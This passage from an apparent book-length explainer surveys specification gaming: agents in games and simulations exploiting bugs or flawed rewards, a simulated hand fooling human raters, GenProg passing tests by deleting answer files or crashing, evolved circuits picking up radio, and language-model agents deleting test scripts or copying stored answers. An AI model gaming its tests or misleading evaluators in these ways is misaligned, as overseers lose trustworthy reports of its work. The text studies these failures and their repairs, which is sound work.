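The developers of NERO, a game in which players train teams of robots, faced a similar choice. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them straight up the walls. The developers removed the bug before releasing the polished version in 2005. Nobody planned to build these robots, so the truer world was the game the developers had in mind. If they had released the game with the bug, climbing walls would have worked there too.

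The common view that exploits of faulty physics vanish in reality depends on the assumption that the agent will eventually leave the software. That assumption is sensible for an aircraft brake or a molecule, but an agent whose job is to play a game can keep exploiting a flaw in the game's rules until somebody patches it.

### Classifying by repair

The replacement test depends on choosing a target. Classifying an exploit by what the researchers changed to stop it also has a problem, because the same behavior can fall into either category depending on the repair. Dharna and colleagues discuss StarCraft II agents that left their area and let the built-in player fight. The researchers stopped this by repairing the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the repair had been a penalty for leaving, the case would have belonged with the flawed rewards instead of the broken environments.

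Another reported case involves StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damage and exploited regenerating shields by wearing a shield down, letting it recover and wearing it down again. This is similar to CoastRunners, where the targets regenerated, and it can also be fixed by changing either the reward or the game. A programmer could stop rewarding damage to a shield that has grown back, or stop shields from growing back. By the replacement test it is a measurement exploit, because regenerating shields are part of the real game and the reward for damage didn't track winning.

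Classification by repair has the advantage of relying on a recorded fact, while the replacement test often has to be a thought experiment. The next engineer can also learn from the record what worked. But many exploits have no recorded repair, including the endless level in Q\*bert and Krcah's falling pole, and others have a misleading one. Sims found that tall creatures could score by falling over, and he stopped this by letting them settle before the test began. His repair changed the simulation's starting conditions, even though real gravity would have toppled the creatures too.

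Two repairs that stop the same behaviour may also differ in strength. Closing the boundary keeps the StarCraft agents in the area however much they would gain by leaving, but a penalty works only if it is larger than that gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a win is worth 10 points, and that the agents win 50 percent of their battles on their own and 90 percent when the built-in player fights for them. Leaving then gains them 4 points on average, so a penalty of 5 points would keep them inside but a penalty of 3 would not. If harder opponents cut only the agents' own win rate, to 30 percent, leaving would gain them 6 points and the 5-point penalty would be too small.

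The replacement test is more useful for predicting what carries over, because it concerns the exploit and the world where the agent will work, while the choice of repair often depends on which code was easiest to change. To apply the test, somebody must decide what the faithful version would be, and reasonable people could disagree about that for Q\*bert. Classifying by repair requires the same decision, since a programmer who rewrites the Atari game so that the level ends has decided that the real Q\*bert is the one its designers intended, not the one Atari owners had been playing for decades.

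## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp: fooling a camera, a person or a success checker

A simulated robot hand won approval for grasping an object it wasn't holding. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it seemed on screen to have grasped it. What counts as holding an object is clear, whereas people can disagree about which version of Q\*bert is the real game. The judges were people watching short videos, and their judgements were the only source of reward.

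### Learning a reward from comparisons

A grasp is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples of behaviour. The agent starts by acting at random, and a program shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of what it does. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them, usually within 3 to 5 seconds.

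A neural network called the *reward model* then learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment of behaviour a number and adds the numbers up over each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises a clip's chance to about 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters so that these predictions match people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn a high predicted reward. The improved policy supplies new clips for people to compare, and the process repeats.

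The method needs little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the project, reported that a person has to review around 0.1 percent of the behaviour. It also presented the repeated feedback as a safety feature, because a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour.

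Feedback of this kind does correct some faults. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies never ended. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Comparisons of later clips can add the missing part, because anyone watching an endless rally can see that the agent isn't winning.

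The grasping hand had a different fault, which the people judging it could not see. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that 10 percent of answers were random. This suits lapses of attention, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but an optical illusion misleads people in the same direction every time. If a false grasp and a real one look equally good, the best-fitting reward model gives them equal total reward, and further comparisons only confirm the mistake. The policy can then earn the same reward either way, and hovering in front of an object takes much less skill than closing fingers around it.

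Giving the reward model the hand's exact position wouldn't necessarily help either, because the model learns to predict what people will choose, not whether the hand is holding the object. In some standard robot tasks, the researchers removed a penalty for large motor forces because a person watching a video can't see them. The videos of the grasping task also left out depth, which became apparent when the hand only appeared to grasp the object.

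### One viewpoint and no depth

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that is a distance X to the side of the line of sight and Z in front of the lens appears in the picture at

x = fX / Z

where f is a constant of the camera. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so one picture can't tell a near point from a suitably placed distant one. To cover an object, the hand only has to be on the straight line between it and the lens.

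The hand's apparent size is only a weak cue to its distance. If the object is 1 metre from the camera and the hand is 20 centimetres closer, the hand looks 25 percent larger than it would at the object (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Someone watching a two-second clip, with no picture of a real grasp for comparison, could easily miss this.

OpenAI's team fixed the task by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. They didn't change the simulated physics and had no reason to, because a real hand can also hover in front of a real object, and the formula above describes real lenses as well as simulated ones. By the replacement test, the hand would still score highly with real physics, but not with a judge who knew whether the fingers were holding the object. The hand is therefore a measurement exploit, but not reward tampering, because it didn't interfere with the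 people or the program that recorded their choices.

A real workbench offers some clues that a plain simulated scene may lack, such as shadows and the slight movement of an object when something touches it. Engineers can also add a second camera at the side, which would show the 20-centimetre gap. But a hand that touches an object without gripping it can look like a grasp from every side. Asking the robot to lift the object is a better test, because an object it isn't gripping stays on the table.

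OpenAI describes the behaviour in a few sentences and a short animation, and gives no figure for how often it occurred. The case is therefore good evidence that such exploits can happen, but little evidence of how common they are.

### NetHack: hallucinating the goal

Automatic success checkers can also count a task as done when it only looks done. NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One task in a research version of the game is to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The program gives a reward of 50 when it detects the Oracle next to the player. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human demonstrations, because an agent that wanders at random almost never gets far enough to receive the reward.

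Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward to encourage sensible play in *Motif*. They used a variant of the comparison method, with the language model Llama 2 in place of people. Llama 2 compared pairs of short messages from the game, such as one announcing that a door has opened, and chose the more promising one. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the agent on the sum of that model's reward and the task's own reward.

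The agent began to complete the task, 40 percent of the time according to Dharna and colleagues and about 30 percent according to Klissarov and colleagues. Yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other characters. It then approached a monster without attacking it. If the agent survived long enough, the monster sometimes came to look like the Oracle, and the checker recorded a success.

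Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, so the game's rules were working correctly. The fault was in the success checker, which relied on how the neighbouring character looked to the player, although the program also tracks what the character really is. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a corrected task in which success doesn't count while the agent is hallucinating. The same method could still solve it, but less often.

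The faulty checker was already in use before this work, but other agents hadn't exploited it. Dharna and colleagues report the researchers' suggestion that the extra reward had produced a stronger search that reached rare parts of the game earlier agents never saw. This is plausible, since the trick requires the agent to survive for a long time, kill a particular monster, eat it and then refrain from fighting. An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find it. Krakovna and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

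Strength is only part of the explanation, though. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The extra reward seems to have made both routes reachable, and a small change in wording determined which one the agent took. Klissarov and colleagues call the failure "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own, but the two together led to a bad result. A success checker's long record without exploits may only mean that no agent has yet been capable enough to find one.

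### Minecraft: credit for items that did not exist

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that Bowen Baker and other OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The agent first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. Rewarding only the finished pickaxe would have given the agent almost nothing to learn from, so they also rewarded the items needed along the way, starting with logs and a crafting table.

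Dharna and colleagues describe how a Minecraft agent got credit for items it had not made. Clicking an item in the game's recipe book lays out its ingredients on a grid. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without having been crafted. The game records no crafting event, consumes no materials and doesn't let the player use the item. But the agent still got the reward, because the reward function detected the item in the inventory.

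This too is a measurement exploit, although one could call it a bug in the simulated world because the inventory showed something that wasn't there. The game's working rules were sound, since a phantom crafting table can't be used to make anything. Only the display was wrong, and the reward function relied on it. If the reward function had counted crafting events, the phantom items would have earned nothing.

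The phantom items were worth much less than the false Oracle, which completed the NetHack task and earned the full reward. In Minecraft, a crafting table was worth 1 point, while the whole sequence up to the first diamond pickaxe was worth about 40. An agent with only a phantom table can't make a wooden pickaxe, so it can't earn most of those points. The later steps therefore check the earlier ones, much as lifting an object checks the grasp.

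This check works only if the agent can already reach the later steps. Dharna and colleagues report that the phantom crafting did not occur in a version of the agent trained further on videos of the early game, which show people making tools properly. That version made iron pickaxes in more than 80 percent of its ten-minute games and diamond pickaxes in 2.5 percent.

The accounts differ on how much harm the exploit did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers thought it was the main reason the agent without the extra training failed to learn even the first steps towards a pickaxe. But in the published results, that agent got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, which requires real tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* suggests that it failed at the next step, smelting iron, because it was very unlikely to try smelting. Perhaps the phantom crafting did more harm in other training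 runs than in the published one.

### A camera-based reward on a real robot

Cameras and learned success detectors now supply the reward in much robot research, but few published experiments test directly whether physical robots exploit them. One reported case, a Roomba that learned to drive backwards, is sourced to a single tweet. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the closest controlled test in *CriticHack*. They trained policies in simulation on a camera-based reward, then ran them on a real robot arm.

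The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues trained some policies with a reward model called Robometer, which estimated the probability that the robot had followed the instruction from eight frames of video. They trained others from the same starting point on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then tested policies from three training runs per reward on a Franka Research 3 arm, without further training.

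| Policy on the real arm (120 trials each) | Opened the middle drawer | Opened a wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the corrected Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures. The difference from training on the simulator's record was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

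The policies trained on Robometer still opened wrong drawers on the real arm. In simulation, they opened the right drawer in about 27 percent of attempts and a wrong one in about 25 percent. On the real arm, the rate for the right drawer fell to 17.5 percent, while the rate for wrong drawers hardly changed. With only 120 trials, the contrast might be partly chance, but nothing suggests that real physics selectively removed the false successes. Opening a wrong drawer requires no impossible motion, so real physics does not rule it out.

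Robometer made the same error on real videos as on simulated ones. Luo and colleagues used it to score videos of the real arm from before any reinforcement learning. The wrong-drawer failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials together. Robometer seemed to detect that a drawer was opening but not which drawer the instruction meant.

### Why success and failure rose together

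Robometer passes an ordinary accuracy test but barely distinguishes successes from wrong-drawer failures. On the starting policy's simulated attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. Most of those failures achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

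Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A standard result is that, with a penalty of strength β, the best policy is the starting policy with the frequency of each attempt multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and the frequencies then rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Under light training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success.

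In Luo and colleagues' simulations, 17 percent of attempts succeeded at the start, 14 percent opened a wrong drawer and 69 percent failed in other ways. Their average scores were 0.64, 0.61 and, by subtraction, about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the formula would raise successes to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures to about 23 percent. The trained policies reached about 27 and 25 percent. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased as the low-scoring failures decreased, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

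This gives a test that takes little effort to run before training. The engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt, and checks whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they could replace. Luo and colleagues applied the test in nine simulated studies, and it was correct in all nine, although they made two of the predictions after training. In a task that required stacking a red cube, the test predicted a problem in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

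Luo and colleagues addressed this by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, the program returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original position, redrew the images and had Robometer score the new ones. If the robot had opened the wrong drawer, that drawer now appeared closed and the attempt earned little reward. This brought wrong-drawer failures on the real arm down to 10.8 percent, although they tested these policies after the others rather than alongside them. The method depends on a simulator, because a real photograph can't be redrawn with the objects back in place. A robot that learns entirely in the real world would need another remedy, such as a reward model trained on examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

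### Learning on the robot itself

Luo and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, so their results don't show what happens when a physical robot learns from its own camera. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on one real robot, with rewards coming only from a model that evaluates video. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro supplied the reward, policies quickly learned behaviour that the model rated as successful when it wasn't.

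To fix this, they trained a dedicated reward model on more than 40,000 videos, many of which they had altered to include mistakes. For example, they reversed short stretches of real videos so that the robot seemed to undo its progress, and trained the model to lower its estimate of that progress. With this model as the reward, robots succeeded on 24 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 with each of the other reward models. Each real-robot task had only one training run, compared with three in simulation, so the real-robot results are weak evidence of how often a physical robot finds a false success. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, and they may be harder to fool.

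Some practical work already uses learned detectors as the only source of reward. *PAKT (2026)* trains robots on assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a computer's memory module. A separate classifier for each task processes images from cameras on the robot's wrist, and the reward is 1 if the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The high threshold reduces credit for doubtful cases, but a loose peg that looks fully inserted can still pass. The policy also partly controls the classifier's view, because the cameras move with the arm. The simulated hand in 2017 had to move in front of a fixed camera, but a robot with a wrist camera could hide a gap by turning its wrist. Tugging on the peg after each apparent success would catch a loose one from any viewpoint.

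## GenProg: passing the tests without repairing the program

GenProg uses artificial evolution to repair faulty programs. It runs each altered program and counts the tests it passes, so its measure of success involves no camera or simulated physics. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), a notice of a prize GenProg won, reports that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 faults in eight open-source programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair. But some of the programs it evolved passed every test while still broken.

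### How GenProg scores a repair

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe a version that repairs programs written in the language C. The user supplies the faulty program and two sets of tests. One set covers behaviour that the program must keep, and the other reproduces the fault. GenProg makes 40 altered copies of the program by deleting statements, swapping them, or inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. It never writes a new statement, because a program that lacks a safety check in one place probably has a similar check in another. It then compiles each copy, runs the tests and calculates

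score = (required-behaviour tests passed) + 10 × (fault tests passed)

GenProg builds the next generation from the high-scoring copies. The search ends when a copy passes every test, or after a fixed number of generations. GenProg then removes every change that doesn't affect the test results.

Le Goues and colleagues define a repair as a change that makes the program pass all its tests. By that definition, such a change counts as a repair whatever else it does to the program.

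In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, describes an early attempt to repair nullhttpd, a small web server. The server answers GET requests, which fetch a page, and POST requests, which send it data. A fault in the POST code let attackers take control of the machine. The team had five tests of required behaviour, such as fetching the home page, but apparently none sent an ordinary POST request. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests at all. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

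The scoring formula explains why one more test was enough, assuming the sixth test sent a harmless POST request and the weights were those published later.

| Version of the server | Score with five tests | Score with six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the fault | 5 | 6 |
| POST removed | 15 | 15 |
| Fault repaired | 15 | 16 |

The missing test also affected where GenProg made its changes. GenProg concentrates on statements that run only during the fault test. Statements that also run during a required-behaviour test get a hundredth of the weight or less. Because the tests included no harmless POST request, GenProg treated all the code for handling POST as a likely location of the fault. About a third of GenProg's changes are deletions, so removing that code was an easy solution to find.

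### The scoring rule: an empty list counts as sorted

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests.

A list is in order if no number is larger than the one after it, so an empty list always passes a check for order. Testing more inputs would not have helped. A correct check must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times. Requiring only the right length is not enough, because a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0.

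The sorting program did return a list with nothing out of order, and the test measured this accurately. The fault was entirely in the rule for success, as it was when the robot arm flipped a Lego block to raise its bottom face.

### The stored reference: deleting the correct answers

In other experiments, the researchers stored the correct output in text files and rewarded programs for producing output close to it. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran. With the files missing, the comparison gave perfect scores to that program and to all the others in its generation.

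Weimer summarises the "fix" as deleting the trusted output and printing nothing, and says it came from a version of GenProg that altered compiled code instead of C. A comparison that treats a missing file as an empty one would show no difference between the deleted file and the program's empty output. If programs that did print something also got full marks, the comparison must have been more lenient than that.

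This is closer to reward tampering than the empty list is. Matching the correct answer was a sensible rule, but a program under test could alter the data the rule relied on. The damage also spread beyond the program that caused it. Once every program has a perfect score, evolution can't select the better ones, and a search that stops at the first perfect score will report a broken program as repaired.

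The researchers could prevent this by storing the answers where the tested programs can't write, or by making a missing answer file count as a failure. The second change alone would stop the false scores, but a program could still wreck the experiment by deleting the files.

### The resource meter: sleeping instead of computing

A randomly altered program may loop forever, so one GenProg project limited how much processor time each program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. The operating system leaves a sleeping program idle, so the program uses almost no processor time however long it runs. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both the looping and the sleeping programs.

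This is the weakest of the three cases. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues report that the sleeping programs passed their tests, and a program that sleeps before printing anything would fail any test that needs output. The programs evaded the limit, but this may have only given them more time.

### The report: a crash recorded as a pass

Weimer describes another exploit at a later stage of measurement. The team was using GenProg on PHP, a program that runs scripts for websites. PHP's test program and GenProg's interpreted the number that the operating system returns when a program ends differently. GenProg evolved a version of PHP that always crashed, because the crash counted as a passed test.

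Weimer doesn't give the exact numbers, but this mistake is easy to make on Unix systems. They combine a program's exit code and the signal that killed it, if there was one, into a single number. A program killed by a memory fault never sets an exit code, so that part of the number is 0, which is also the usual code for success. A test program that reads only the exit code will therefore record a crash as a pass.

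| Part of the measure | Fault | Sounder check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | An empty list counted as sorted | Compare the output's contents with the input's |
| Stored reference | Tested programs could delete the answers | Protect the files, and fail the test if they are missing |
| Resource meter | Only processor time counted | Limit elapsed time as well |
| Report of the result | A crash looked like a success | Treat any abnormal ending as a failure |

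Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. These checks take little effort, and they would have exposed the flaw in the sorting test and probably the misread crash. They would have missed the deleted answers, because an empty program leaves the files unchanged, and the web server without POST, which still served pages properly.

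### No simulator to leave

GenProg ran actual programs on an actual operating system, not in a simulator. The tests, files and clock were ordinary software of the kind companies use every day. In the earlier sum, S − R is therefore zero, and the whole gap between score and value is R − V. The hand that only appeared to grasp also exploited the measure, but it did so in a simulated scene, so one could still ask whether a real robot would do the same. That question doesn't arise for GenProg's empty list, because a real program produced it.

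According to Weimer, GenProg created programs with real side effects. Some killed the process that had started them, and others used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, sent a warning about spam. The programs probably gained no points from these side effects.

The web server partly supports the objection that a set of tests is itself a small artificial world, since users will send requests that no test includes. The server did exactly what its owners wanted on the five tests of required behaviour, and the harm would appear only when someone sent a legitimate POST request. That resembles what *Physical AI* calls a distribution gap, in which training never covered a situation that arises later. The objection doesn't apply to the sorting program, which gave wrong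 answers on the same inputs used to test it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a patch is an exploit. Le Goues and colleagues describe a fault in PHP that attackers could trigger by replacing a single character throughout a very long text. GenProg's patch disabled single-character replacement, so PHP returned the text unchanged. The patch passed all the tests, none of which seems to have required an ordinary single-character replacement. Le Goues and colleagues consider it acceptable because administrators often switch off a feature to close a security hole, but they warn that losing a feature could do harm elsewhere. For example, a website that relied on replacing single characters would have a new bug.

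Tests for ordinary software can also be wrong without any pressure from evolution. Weimer found tests in large open-source projects that passed only before a certain date. Another test generated a random identifier beginning with 999 but, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996. If the next digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, correct code fails that test nine times out of ten.

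### Language-model agents graded by tests

Language models now write and repair programs, and developers often grade them in much the same way, by running tests, so the same parts of the measure fail. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a set of experiments on models that operate a computer, GPT-5.2 failed for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the test script. Other agents have copied stored answers, written output that satisfies a shallow check, or changed how a program's speed is measured.

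Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often this happens in tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. The study used a set of rules to check the record of each attempt for six kinds of exploit. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples after its initial training on text, used an exploit in 0.6 percent of attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, did so in 13.9 percent. The 95 percent intervals, 0.1 to 2.6 and 10.0 to 18.5, don't overlap. But the two models' entire later training differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

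Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and the exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The relative increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

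The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Cheating ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Measurement | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Thaman | Attempts that break at least one rule, even if the final answer is correct |
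| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An average of eight rates, each with its own definition |
| Gray Swan | Runs with any cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |

These rates can't be pooled because they measure different things. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count a sale if it is invalid and lets the model reach its quota, but in a customer-service setting they measure how much more often the model withholds a rating link from angry customers than from friendly ones. Gray Swan's definition also covers crossing a boundary, and one of its examples is an agent that freed disk space by deleting a file another team still needed.

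Even closely related comparisons give very different results. Thaman's rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is about 23 times the rate for V3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, another related model trained with reinforcement learning, and found an increase of only 56 percent. Rates also vary with the software that connects a model to its tools. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, reported gaming rates of 10 to 48 percent with one such system and no gaming with another.

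Thaman used remedies familiar from GenProg: moving answer data out of the agents' reach, protecting the scoring files and making the checks stricter. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate hardly changed.

GenProg finds these flaws by making random changes and keeping those that score well, whereas a language-model agent can read the test and plan around it. Among models whose reasoning was visible, Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 percent of exploits. GenProg also needs the score to guide its search, while these agents exploited tests during evaluations that weren't training them. Despite these differences, both ended up removing the means of checking their work, which suggests that the weakness lies largely in the tests.

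The resemblance is not evidence that language models got this behaviour from GenProg. A model may have read about GenProg in its training text, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero had the same initial training, so reading alone can't explain the difference between them. Showing that behaviour spreads from one system to another takes a different kind of experiment, such as the one Vaid (2026) describes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Language-model agents that rarely cheated alone could see their teammates' work, and 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

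## Evolved circuits: exploiting real physics that nobody had modelled

GenProg ran without simulated physics, but its programs could exploit only other software. In two experiments on electronic circuits, artificial evolution worked directly on hardware, so any physical effect on a circuit could also affect its score. One circuit came to depend on the piece of silicon where it had evolved, and others scored highly by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. Inaccurate simulators therefore can't be the only reason agents exploit their environment.

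### Thompson's chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 4,096 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner, and a string of 1,800 bits specified what those 100 cells did and how they were connected.

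The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, which are signals that switch abruptly between two voltages. One repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times (10 kHz). Ideally, the output would stay at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a capacitor that takes a known time to charge, but Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

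A program loaded 50 configurations onto the real chip in turn. It played each one ten half-second tones in random order and scored the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, whose other 49 members were offspring with an average of 2.7 random changes each. At about five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, though rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100.

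This measure of success was hard to cheat. The output could only range between 0 and 5 volts, so a circuit needed a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other to get the maximum score. Presenting the tones in random order also made it harder to score well by following a fixed pattern. Lehman and colleagues describe another experiment in which edible and poisonous items always alternated, and neural networks learned to alternate between eating and not eating without using any information about the food.

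Thompson had also closed one loophole by hand. A circuit that copies its input to its output has nearly the same average voltage at both frequencies, so it should score zero. But small errors in the measuring equipment gave such circuits a little credit, enough for evolution to get stuck on them. Thompson removed the credit by giving the two averages weights that differed by about 0.7 percent.

### Cells with no connection to the output

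To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. Fixing some caused a few stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing one of the others badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used the result of its operation. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

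Engineers normally treat a logic cell as a switch that is either on or off and affects only the cells wired to it. This approximation makes it possible to design large circuits, and manufacturers build chips so that it holds when circuits follow the usual design rules. Thompson's experiment didn't enforce those rules, so evolution could use any physical behaviour of the transistors.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. The frequency above which the output stayed at a steady 5 volts rose from 4.5 kHz at the normal temperature to more than 10 kHz in the warm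 chip.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 percent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of that chip. Thompson's measurements show a milder dependence on temperature. The circuit tolerated a change of several degrees, and its performance declined gradually beyond that. It did perform worse on a second chip of the same model.

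### An oscillator that was really a radio

An oscillator generates its own repeating signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors. Oscillators usually need a capacitor for timing, and large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. The transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches that let a computer connect them in any combination.

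A circuit's score had three ingredients:

- the strength, or amplitude, of its output, even if the output was only noise;
- how close its average frequency was to 25 kHz;
- how steady the frequency was, measured as the lowest reading divided by the highest.

Layzell had first tried rewarding only real oscillation, but random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to select. Rewarding any output gave it a starting point. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up a signal from outside, such as the 50 Hz hum of mains electricity in Britain, so the frequency counted only if it was above 60 Hz.

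Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial and led to an open switch, whose very high resistance kept the faint signals from draining away. Many of the circuits that didn't oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near them.

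The tests were too short for the score to reveal the radios. Each took only 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, which is 2 milliseconds in all, or about 50 cycles at 25 kHz. In an invented example, a signal drifts between 24 and 26 kHz in that time. The lowest reading divided by the highest is 0.92, so the signal keeps 92 percent of the credit for frequency. If the same signal drifts between 10 and 40 kHz over a full second, a one-second test would give a ratio of 0.25. The equipment may also have responded too slowly to show rapid changes within 2 milliseconds, since Layzell allowed it 5 milliseconds to settle before each test.

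The radios depended on both the signals in the air and the weak measure. The circuits would have had nothing to amplify in a shielded room, and such weak and unsteady signals would have scored badly under a stricter measure. A simulator with the same scoring rule would not have produced a radio either, unless its programmer had thought to include radio waves. Bird and Layzell use this point to argue that simulated evolution can't invent truly new senses, because the programmer must decide in advance what a device can detect. They welcomed the radio because the device had evolved its own sensor, even though it was useless as an oscillator.

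### Which repair would have stopped it?

Bird and Layzell don't report testing a repair, but their description suggests several. The most direct is to put the board in a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. This would stop the radios without changing the score. But the score would still reward noise, which can reach a circuit in other ways, such as through its power supply.

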